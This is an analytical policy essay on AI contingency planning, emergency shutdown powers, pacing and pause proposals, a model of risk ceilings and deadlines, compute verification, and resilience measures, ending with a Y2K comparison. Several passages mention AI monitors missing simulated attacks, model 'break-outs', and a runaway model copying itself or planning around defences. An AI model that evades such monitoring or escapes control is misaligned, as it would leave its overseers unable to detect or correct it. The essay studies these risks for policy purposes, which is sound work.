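Exercises test whether people could carry out a contingency plan under pressure. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times, with participants acting as the US National Security Council's top committee. Such a game can reveal that two agencies each expect the other to act, or that nobody has the data centre operator's phone number, but it can't predict how a real AI would behave.

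AI companies hold exercises too. OpenAI says its teams work through a range of possible scenarios (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). But Curi reports that the industry's planning for the aftermath of a disaster focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because executives want to influence the laws that would follow. This planning serves the companies and does little to protect the public, so governments should not count it as part of their own contingency planning.

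### How much speed preparation costs

Detection slows a company more than writing or rehearsing a plan does. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, and says that its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The monitoring does slow a company that is short of chips, but by much less than 20%, because it covers only part of the company's work.

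Response can also do harm, but even a small gain in safety would outweigh the harm from a single pause. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths, cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points would justify delaying the whole field by two weeks. OpenAI's pause affected only part of one company's work.

False alarms could change that conclusion. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 jobs a year, ten of which are dangerous, and its monitor catches half of the dangerous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. The monitor would raise five real alarms and about 100 false ones. If staff settled each false alarm in a day and stopped only the job concerned, the delay would be small. If every alarm stopped all frontier work for two weeks, the false ones would add up to nearly four years of pauses for each year of operation. A workable plan therefore needs first steps that cause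 little disruption, such as pausing one job, and must require much stronger evidence for more disruptive ones.

The June order shows how hard it can be to tell whether an alarm was false. It ended after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic said the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government did not publish the order or its reasons, so outsiders could not judge whether it had prevented an attack or needlessly interrupted people's work.

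### Misuse and false reassurance

Secrecy also makes it easier to abuse an emergency power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. That speculation is not evidence of a political motive. But a government that could shut down a company's main product without explanation could use that power to threaten any company that displeased it.

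Safeguards against abuse take time, which is scarce in an emergency. The British plan would require as much notice as possible and let operators challenge a shutdown in the High Court. Lieu's bill prioritizes speed. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and a federal court could review it later. The bill sets no expiry date for orders. If the government could act at once, but its order expired after a few days unless a judge renewed it, the process would keep most of its speed and lasting misuse would be much harder.

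Some critics, including the Washington Examiner in *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), think the switch itself is the danger. The headline is exaggerated, but a central off switch for AI would be an attractive target for hackers and hostile states, especially once hospitals and power grids depended on AI. That is a good reason to require backups before anyone installs the switch.

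A plan could also make people feel safer than they are. Anthropic tested its monitoring with 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), half of the attacks escaped detection all ten times, and the monitoring caught only eight every time. Publishing such results is useful, because a government that knew only that monitoring existed might allow a more dangerous model than it otherwise would. OpenAI's pre-deployment tests also missed failures that appeared in July during limited internal use of a long-running model, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

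Lieu writes that brakes let cars go fast. That is true if the brakes work, but drivers who trust faulty brakes are worse off than those who know they have none and slow down. Before regulators allow faster AI development because a contingency plan exists, they should see the plan succeed in realistic exercises.

### Plans under commercial pressure

Companies can also drop their plans. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was preparing to go public and reportedly described the change as streamlining.

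Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said that the preparedness team still existed and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story and now understands that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) was updated to include the denial, but it noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

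The two accounts differ less than the headlines suggest. Both report that Scandinaro has left the post and that biological risks and cybersecurity have separate leaders. Whether this amounts to disbanding a team depends partly on what counts as a team. It would be wrong to state as fact that OpenAI dismantled its Preparedness work, particularly since the company slowed Astra's development in August under the policy the team was known for.

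The new structure could be better because it puts the people who assess risks closer to those who build the models. But the risk assessors may also find it harder to stop a product that their own colleagues want to release. OpenAI's record gives some reason for concern. It disbanded its superalignment team in 2024, and Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that it moved the mission alignment team's seven employees to other teams in early 2026.

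An if-then commitment is most likely to fail when keeping it starts to cost money, because the company can usually rewrite it. Putting the commitment into law would help only if the penalty were large enough. According to TNW, OpenAI's revenue is running at over $40 billion a year, or about $110 million a day. Lieu's bill would fine a company at most $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, so a company of that size could ignore the order and still keep more than four fifths of its revenue.

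## Slowing or halting development: risk limits, deadlines and pauses

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to rivals that do not, so most proposals for slowing AI would have governments hold every company to the same rule. Proposals range from only developing the tools for a slowdown to halting most AI progress worldwide, perhaps for decades.

### Slowing without stopping

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. Stan reported 1,134 signatures on 28 July (*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the total has since reached 1,171. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

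The statement would not stop any development by itself, and nobody would lose any benefit until a government used the tools. That probably made it easier for people with different views to sign. In the comments, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" that no company will leave on its own, while John Schulman of Thinking Machines mainly wants labs to start designing ways to coordinate.

Amodei, who also signed, went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he called on companies to improve their models more slowly, without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can learn a lot from today's models. When others proposed a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense, because studying alignment in the models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Gibson (2026) reports in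 *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that leaders of some other large AI companies have backed a slowdown.

In November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests and audits, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block dangerous training or releases. A "waiting period" of perhaps 60 to 90 days would stop companies from using a much more capable new model to develop the next one. Doctors and scientists could use the new model in the meantime, so this rule would sacrifice few immediate benefits.

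The waiting period would not gain much time either. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He generously assumes that the waiting period starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

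Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a stronger limit. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power (compute), an independent auditor would check these disclosures, and a cap would limit the share spent on making AI more capable. They expect AI progress to accelerate rapidly once AI automates its own development, an "intelligence explosion" that they estimate a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by about a year. In one illustration, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises customers' share from 19% to 51%. People who use existing models would benefit from that but wait longer for better ones.

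### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic has already slowed down a little on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* on 30 November that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident prompted the decision. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's reasons, which are mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it.

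Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods during the delay. Anthropic is also testing a 14-day waiting period. If it kept that rule throughout the automation of AI research, the same two milestones would arrive about two and four weeks later, respectively.

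The two-to-three-day estimate doesn't measure what Anthropic achieves in the six weeks. Better security could prevent a theft whether or not dangerous capabilities arrive later. But the delay is close to negligible as a way of gaining time.

### Delaying superintelligence for years

Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. The milder and stricter proposals differ largely because of this disagreement about how long safety work needs.

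The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes what such an agreement could look like. In its Plan A scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and the world delays superintelligence until 2040. Companies publish all their AI research, dozens catch up with the leaders, and they slowly increase their models' capabilities together. The plan also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's AI computers.

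Under Plan A, people could keep using and improving AI but would have to wait for whatever only superintelligence can provide. The project expects companies to build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years, so waiting until 2040 would mean a delay of roughly 4 to 13 years. Publishing all research would make cheating easier to notice and keep one company from gaining control of everything, but it would also leave many more companies able to race if the deal collapsed. The project recommends Plan A but does not predict that governments will adopt it.

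The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* would ban the development of superintelligence but not of other AI. It sets no date for lifting the ban and no procedure for deciding when there is enough scientific consensus and public support to do so. The ban could therefore last for decades or end as soon as a government declared these conditions met.

A ban also needs a definition that courts can apply. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) raises this problem for bans on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the next generation of AI. Lorica, who thinks an AI catastrophe is fairly unlikely, asks whether a company would break such a ban by letting a coding agent improve its training software. It would be at least as hard to tell when a model under development had become a superintelligence, and by then it might be too late to stop.

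### A worldwide halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, mostly avoids this problem by limiting quantities that inspectors can measure. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a leading open model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the treaty would have prohibited its training.

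Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their rated speed, they would take around two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. Small groups could therefore evade monitoring but would struggle to train a banned model in secret.

Better algorithms could make models more capable without more compute, so the treaty would also restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. People could keep using current AI applications that are safe, but they might wait decades for better general-purpose models. The institute concedes that the treaty would also hurt industry and financial markets, give up the US lead, and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, and that inspections could leak sensitive information.

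It judged the treaty technically sufficient if governments implemented it in 2025, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. A halt agreed now would preserve models that are much more useful than those of 2025, but also more dangerous.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

Many people who want to slow AI promise both that the danger will stay below a limit and that the delay will be short enough to stop a rival from taking the lead. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan, calculates when a regulator can keep both promises.

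Gan's model begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. A lab divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, they receive 45%, 50% and 5%, and the period takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard rate is

(h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

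Here h is the state hazard of running the current model, k is the step hazard of each advance in capability, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Safety research increases S, which lowers the danger from every later model.

The ceiling is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies, or about 1.6% each. The deadline is that no stage of development may arrive more than 12 months late. The argument then has four steps:

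1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. (A monthly hazard can exceed 1 because it is a rate. At 2.82, the chance of catastrophe within a month is 94%.)
2. To bring that hazard under the ceiling, safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
3. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months.
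4. The lab has 30 months, which are the 18 at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

The work can therefore be completed if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less than 0.57 times as productive (17.2 divided by 30), no policy can meet both commitments. The real minimum is higher, because this figure assumes that a lab puts all its compute into safety, and such a lab would never build the final model.

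### Learn, then replay

Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy comes fairly close to the minimum. For the first year, the lab stops improving its AI and devotes all its compute to safety. It then follows the original full-speed path one year late. Because its compute has quadrupled during the year, it needs only an eighth of the total for capability research, instead of half, and the other seven eighths go to safety.

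This policy satisfies both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. It needs one more halving than the minimum because advancing at full pace doubles the hazard of the final stage. At 0.69, the total risk of catastrophe is 8%. Full speed carries a 75% risk at the assumed productivity and would carry a higher risk at 0.69. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody yet knows whether another policy could satisfy both promises.

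Customers would get nothing for 30 months but would lose only 13% of the five-year value, because compute doubles every six months and the later years count for far more. The model's 13% figure understates the loss, because it depends on the company continuing to double its compute, which it could hardly do after two and a half years without sales unless a government paid for it. Hospitals and laboratories that relied on the company's models would also have to do without them.

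A regulator who was sure that safety research was at least as productive as assumed could choose a version in which customers would lose much less. The lab would learn for seven and a half months, then give 39% of its compute to customers, 40% to safety research and 21% to capability research. The risk would again be 8%. Customers would lose only 4.1% of the five-year value, though they would still lose about half of the first two years' services.

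### One group's judgements

The 18 months, the 75% risk and the one-year deadline are judgements of the AI Futures Project, not estimates Gan made from data. The project also guessed that strict regulation would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this cut as the effect of a year's pause and uses it to set the productivity of safety research. The model's inputs therefore assume that a year of safety work would achieve a lot, so its results cannot show that it would.

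Gan also reran the calculation with full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%. The thresholds stayed at 0.57 and 0.69, but only because the ceiling was lowered in proportion. With a 5% risk, the combined ceiling becomes 0.0018 a month instead of 0.0492. If the full-speed risk were 5% and a regulator kept the original ceiling, the final model's state hazard would be about twice the ceiling, and just over one halving would be enough. People who think the danger is much lower should therefore expect the two promises to be much easier to keep, unless they also want a much stricter limit.

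In a slower scenario, where full-speed development takes 36 months, the thresholds fall slightly to 0.50 and 0.59. In that scenario, learn-then-replay reduces five-year services by 43%, since customers have to wait four years.

A monthly ceiling can also allow a high cumulative risk. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the cumulative risk would be 77%. A cap on cumulative risk would protect people more directly.

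### What to do with the extra time

Gan also compares several simpler rules. Each rule in the table delays development by up to a year, except the last, which causes no delay. In both columns, the hazards are scaled so that developing at full speed carries a 75% risk.

| Rule | Risk at the assumed productivity | Risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum compute shares for customers and safety | 16% | 60% |
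| Pause, with the freed compute used for safety | 20% | 54% |
| Pause, with all compute used for customers | 63% | 69% |
| Ceiling, met by slowing down when necessary | 65% | Over 99% |
| Only older models allowed in AI research | 68% | 87% |
| More safety research at customers' expense | 46% | 68% |

The pause that moves compute into safety research lowers the risk more than four times as much as the one that uses it to serve customers. Even without a pause, moving compute from customers to safety research is better than a year's pause spent serving customers.

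The risk ceiling performs surprisingly badly. A lab that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling does much of its safety work late and spends many months close to the ceiling. Learn-then-replay has the same ceiling and the same one-year delay, but leaves a risk of only 2% at the assumed productivity because the lab does so much safety work first. If safety research is weak, the ceiling can increase the risk by prolonging the most dangerous period.

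In Gan's main scenario, an early pause works best, whereas Bostrom favours one just before launch. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months of development. By then the current model is already hazardous, and little development remains that could be made safer by what researchers learn during a pause. The best time moves to about month 9 if safety research triples in productivity as models improve and half of the early knowledge goes out of date. Even then, a 12-month pause at month 9 lowers the risk by only three percentage points more than one at the start.

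### Rivals

The one-year deadline may be too long. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the deadline in Gan's formulas is six months instead of 12, the minimum productivity rises from 0.57 to 0.72, and the productivity needed for learn-then-replay rises from 0.69 to 0.91. This would leave almost no room for safety research to be less productive than expected.

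In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from American models and could steal American methods. This is plausible, and it is why the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up even though the US lead is only four to eight months. But the effect would weaken as Chinese companies did more of their own research. Gan's model cannot test this argument because it treats the rival as a fixed deadline and leaves out how the rival would react.

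Amodei would use the existing lead and keep restricting exports of AI chips to China. He rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and would then negotiate. If China refused a deal, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. His plan would still give up some of the lead before anyone knew whether China would agree.

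### Verification

In November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing meant or how to do it. Compute caps and waiting periods are now fairly concrete answers, but some rules would be much easier for inspectors to check than others.

| Rule | What inspectors must establish | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | Where the chips are and what they are doing | Hidden chips, better algorithms |
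| Cap on capability research | How a company divides its compute | Telling safety research from capability research |
| Waiting period | Which models help to develop the next one | Deciding which models count as new |
| Risk ceiling | The chance of catastrophe each month | Nobody can measure it reliably |

Limits on training are the most practical to verify, because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Under the draft treaty, governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access at first. Later, tamper-resistant devices on the chips might detect whether a chip was training a new model or running an existing one.

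Research is harder to police because finding a better algorithm may require few chips. The treaty would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, while Plan A would rely partly on making research public. Both approaches would probably catch large projects more often than small ones.

A risk ceiling targets the danger most directly, but it is the hardest rule to enforce. Given METR's doubts about its own methods, an assessor could not credibly tell a 1% monthly risk from a 3% one. For now, governments would do better to cap compute and use risk assessments as a reason to tighten the cap.

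### Accumulated computing power

The number of chips and data centres can keep growing during a pause, so development may jump ahead when the pause ends. Leicht thinks halting AI and resuming later from a worse position would be a "blunder". In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start delays the final AI by only about five months, because the lab resumes with four times as much compute.

A pause can lower risk even if the lab catches up afterwards. Gan considers a pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety. If it comes at the start, it still lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points, because the lab later spends less time running dangerous models. If it comes after about month 13, it raises the risk. But Gan assumes that advancing twice as fast creates only twice the hazard per month. If haste also makes people careless, even the early pause could raise the risk.

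A regulator can prevent most of the jump by continuing to limit compute for capability research after the pause. Learn-then-replay does this by cutting capability research's share of compute from a half to an eighth. Governments ending a worldwide halt could also raise the limit on training in small steps. They would have to agree on those steps beforehand, because every company would want to use its idle chips immediately.

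### Delayed cures

Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Any proposal that delays better medicine will cause similar losses for other families, and long halts would cause many more than short ones.

The example at the start of the comparison of delay and risk can show how much each delay would have to improve safety. The table counts only the lives of people alive today and leaves out other dangers during the wait.

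| Length of delay | Cut in extinction risk needed if AI would avert 10% of deaths | If it would avert 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, as with the compute cap | 0.08 percentage points | 0.4 points |
| 10 years, roughly as in Plan A | 0.8 points | 3.8 points |
| 30 years, as in a long halt | 2.3 points | 11 points |

Almost anyone who thinks researchers would use a one-year delay well could easily justify it. Someone who accepts AI researchers' median risk estimate of 5% could also support Plan A if it removed most of that risk. But if AI would prevent half of all deaths, that person would have to give weight to future generations to justify a 30-year halt. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone could easily justify a halt of that length.

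Which column applies depends on what the rule prohibits. A ban on superintelligence alone would deprive patients only of what superintelligence could add. The draft treaty would also stop most improvement in general models, so it would have to reduce risk more than a narrower ban of the same length to justify the deaths it would cause.

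## Proposals for caution without panic

Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at a few per cent and expects large medical gains from AI will find a long halt to its development hard to accept. They may still want governments to act on the worst cases, but only with measures that make sense however the evidence turns out.

### What makes a response proportionate

A response to a possible catastrophe is proportionate if the burden it imposes matches the strength of the evidence, people can tighten or withdraw it as they learn more, and it is worth having even if the worst case never happens.

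Chisholm and Clarke's "dual purpose" policies, such as early detection of outbreaks, meet the last condition. Suppose a detection system costs $10 billion a year and saves $8 billion a year by catching ordinary epidemics early (both figures are invented). Protection against an AI-designed plague then has to be worth only the remaining $2 billion a year. If the ordinary savings reached $10 billion, even someone who saw no danger from AI could support the system.

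In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call an intervention "extraordinary" if it restricts people because of harms that have not happened yet, burdens the makers of a tool instead of those who misuse it, or bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations and executive orders. They argue that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. They accept that precaution is sometimes right, but less often when a milder measure would deal with the same risk.

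The burden of precautions should match the evidence, but precautions have to start before there is proof that a superintelligence is dangerous, because that proof might arrive with the disaster. *Radical Optionality* argues that governments should build up their ability to oversee AI now. It assumes that transformative AI may arrive within ten years and that nobody knows what it will be able to do. One way to build that ability is to hire and train experts, which commits a government to very little.

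### From transparency to binding tests

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) sets out three principles for dealing with AI risk. Amodei published the essay in January, eight months before he called for slowing development.

He wants people to avoid "doomerism", by which he means treating catastrophe as inevitable and, more broadly, thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. He thinks some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, and that their demands for extreme action without evidence led to a backlash. By 2025 and 2026, he says, AI's opportunities were driving many political decisions, although the real danger was closer. He offers no data for this impression, and rivalry with China and the money invested in AI could explain the shift just as well.

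He also asks people to admit uncertainty. AI may advance more slowly than he expects, the risks he describes may never appear, and he may have missed others. He wants governments to intervene as "surgically" as possible, because rules can destroy economic value, backfire, and coerce people whose scepticism may turn out to be right. In January he therefore favoured limited rules while people learned whether the evidence supported stronger ones.

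Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why Anthropic had first asked only for transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents. In 2023 and 2024 he could foresee AI-designed weapons and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but not what form they would take or how to test for them. Rules written too early might have missed the main risks. He says Anthropic had repeatedly seen this problem in its own voluntary policies, where a fixed list of requirements can easily put 95% of the compliance effort into things that hardly matter.

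What changed his mind was mainly Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how seriously frontier models could threaten cybersecurity. He now wants something like the system that the US Federal Aviation Administration runs for aircraft:

- Qualified outsiders would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
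- The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
- Developers would have to protect their models' weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly.

The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei would reserve harsher measures for systems that are more like nuclear material than aircraft.

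The power to block a model is fairly extraordinary by Narayanan and Kapoor's criteria, because it is precautionary and applies to the toolmaker. But Congress would create it by ordinary legislation. In June, the evidence was much better for cyberattacks than for loss of control, although the break-outs that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer have since narrowed the gap.

Amodei would loosen rules outside AI development, where he worries more that regulators will hold up useful inventions than that they will miss dangers. He wants drug regulators to decide now what it would take to accept computer predictions of toxicity and dosage, so that they can drop unnecessary tests as soon as the predictions are good enough. Strict rules for the most powerful models are compatible with faster approval for the drugs those models help design, and having both would help society pursue AI's benefits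 while preparing for the worst.

### A developer's interest in its own rules

Anthropic could profit from the rules its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes. Large companies can afford audits that would strain smaller rivals, and a warning that a model is dangerously capable also advertises the model. Private testers might go easy on developers if the developers paid them. And the evidence that persuaded Amodei came largely from his own company's product.

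Two reasonable replies are that the rules would bind Anthropic too and that a threshold based on computing power would spare most small companies. The export order that took Anthropic's models offline in June also shows how much a leading developer can lose when a government has this kind of power. Amodei also writes that neither companies nor governments can safely be trusted with AI on their own. He wants AI companies to divide power internally more than most businesses do, as Anthropic does with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission. He rejects the popular industry view that AI has a public relations problem and needs "better marketing", because he thinks people are worried about real risks.

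Amodei's stake in the rules is a good reason for legislators to get the details from somebody else, though it doesn't make the rules bad. Legislators could have the regulator set the threshold and choose the testers, and pay for the tests with a levy on all large developers.

### Institutions as the slow step

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a new research organisation and explain the outlook behind it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations change. They sort other views by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these bottlenecks seriously. AI executives who predict a century of progress in a few years tend to ignore the bottlenecks, as do many of the industry's fiercest critics, who concentrate on slowing the technology. People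 who mainly want to protect existing professions and procedures take the bottlenecks seriously but not AI's potential, and may block improvements such as self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

In medicine, this means accepting that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs and looking for ways to make trials faster. Amodei takes a similar position on drug approval, even though Kapoor and colleagues cite his forecast for medicine as an example of the view they reject.

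Slow institutions give people time to adapt to new jobs and new medicines, but they offer much less protection against catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and neither would a runaway model. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want a broad set of defences besides alignment, and they regard societal resilience as the most neglected. They also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced in their first test. Models are improving so fast that this result may not hold for long, and the researchers plan to repeat the test regularly.

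Another argument for resilience is that the alternative, non-proliferation, is weak for AI. Nuclear non-proliferation works partly because enriched uranium is hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known, and freely available models are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict open models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. This argument is strong for models that developers have already published, but weaker for training the next generation, which depends on specialised chips.

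### Measures that help in ordinary emergencies

Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes what OpenAI's nonprofit foundation wants to fund. His list overlaps a good deal with Narayanan and Kapoor's, though they are much more critical of the industry. The table combines the main proposals from both with one for utilities.

| Measure | Use in ordinary emergencies | Use against AI dangers | What could defeat it |
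|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Flu, natural pandemics | Early warning of an engineered pathogen | A pathogen that spreads widely before anyone falls ill |
| Protective equipment, indoor air cleaning | Flu, wildfire smoke | Slows any airborne pathogen, known or new | Spread by other routes |
| Screening of DNA orders | Careless or illegal purchases | Keeps materials from attackers | Suppliers that don't screen |
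| Security testing and rewards for reporting flaws | Ransomware in hospitals and schools | Fewer openings for AI-run attacks | Flaws that attackers find first |
| Manual backups for power and water | Storms, equipment failures | Keeps services running if an AI control system fails | Damage too wide or too long for staff to manage |

Timing matters most for power and water systems. In the 1990s, utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and they have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, fear that the same thing is happening with AI, with more at stake. AI is starting to manage the systems that supply data centres with electricity and water, so each depends on the other. As AI replaces staff, fewer people will be able to step in when it fails. *Load-Bearing* calls for safeguards now, before it becomes too expensive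 to change course.

These measures would be most useful against attacks and accidents that leave most institutions working. A superintelligence could study the defences and plan around them, although well-protected computers would give a runaway model fewer places to copy itself. Disease surveillance and cyber defence would not remove a government that had used AI to make its rule permanent. Amodei thinks attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology, so protection might be partial even against biological attack. Narayanan and Kapoor argue for resilience only as a defence against misuse, and Zaremba treats the safety of the models themselves as a separate task.

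Resilience is also harder to organise than restriction. A president can restrict a company with one order, but stronger cyber defence requires Congress, several agencies and thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities to act. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is why governments have done so little. Among private funders, the OpenAI Foundation is finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expects to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research combined in the coming years.

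### The year-2000 problem

If a precaution works, nothing happens, and people may conclude that they never needed it. The standard example is Y2K, the year-2000 problem. Early programmers saved memory by storing years as two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and calculate wrongly or shut down. The United States spent about $100 billion on checks and repairs, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. The date change brought hundreds of reported faults, including late Medicare payments and trouble with a spy satellite, but no serious disruption. The historian Zachary Loeb says in KSJD's radio interview *Y2K* (2024) that when people do what a crisis requires, others often remember it "as being a joke".

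Some of the money spent on Y2K was probably wasted. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, notes that countries that did far less also had few problems. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and its head estimated months before the deadline that only 15% of Italians knew what the problem was. Small businesses and schools that had done nothing also reopened with few difficulties. Some evidence was available before the deadline. Consultants had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000, but no critical system was reported to have failed in 1999. Quiggin concludes that most organisations should have repaired systems when they broke ("fix on failure") and thoroughly checked only the few that could not be allowed to stop.

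Defenders of the spending reply that the laggards benefited from other people's work. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains that software companies issued their patches worldwide, which protected people who had not prepared. The Senate committee adds that many countries did more in the last two months than outsiders realised, and some switched to manual operation or kept extra staff on standby. Failures abroad may also have gone unreported. In Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug*, the committee's chairman says many people were too embarrassed to mention theirs. A columnist in Communications of the ACM guessed that 99% of the money was well spent.

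That guess is hard to believe. Although shared patches mean Italy's experience doesn't prove that the whole world could have ignored the problem, they can't explain why so little went wrong with the millions of individual devices that nobody in Italy had checked. The committee itself reported that tests in late 1999 put the failure rate of embedded chips at 0.001%, compared with earlier forecasts of 2–3%. It still judged the effort justified by what people knew in 1998 and early 1999, and it found lasting benefits, such as modernised systems and better contacts between government and industry.

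Quiggin blames the overspending on Y2K on one-sided incentives. A manager who advised waiting would take the blame for any failure, and in the United States might face a lawsuit, while a manager who overspent could credit the spending when nothing went wrong. He recommends officially assigning someone to argue against the consensus, and auditing preventive programmes afterwards. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion on Y2K and accounted for it in a 17-page report. In AI, the incentives may often favour too little caution, because a company that delays a model loses customers whether or not the delay prevented any harm. Audits would help there too, since a record of what the tests caught is the best defence against the charge that they were pointless.

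Waiting to fix problems until after a failure would be reasonable for an office chatbot. It would be a terrible policy for a water system with no manual controls, and it would be impossible to carry out if a superintelligence had killed everyone.

### Frightening messages

Most psychological research on whether fear makes people act has looked at health campaigns. Pacific Standard's *Boo! Now, Do What I Say* reports on an analysis of 127 papers, which found that frightening messages usually had some of the intended effect, though not a large one. One of the researchers, Dolores Albarracín, said there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which such messages backfired.

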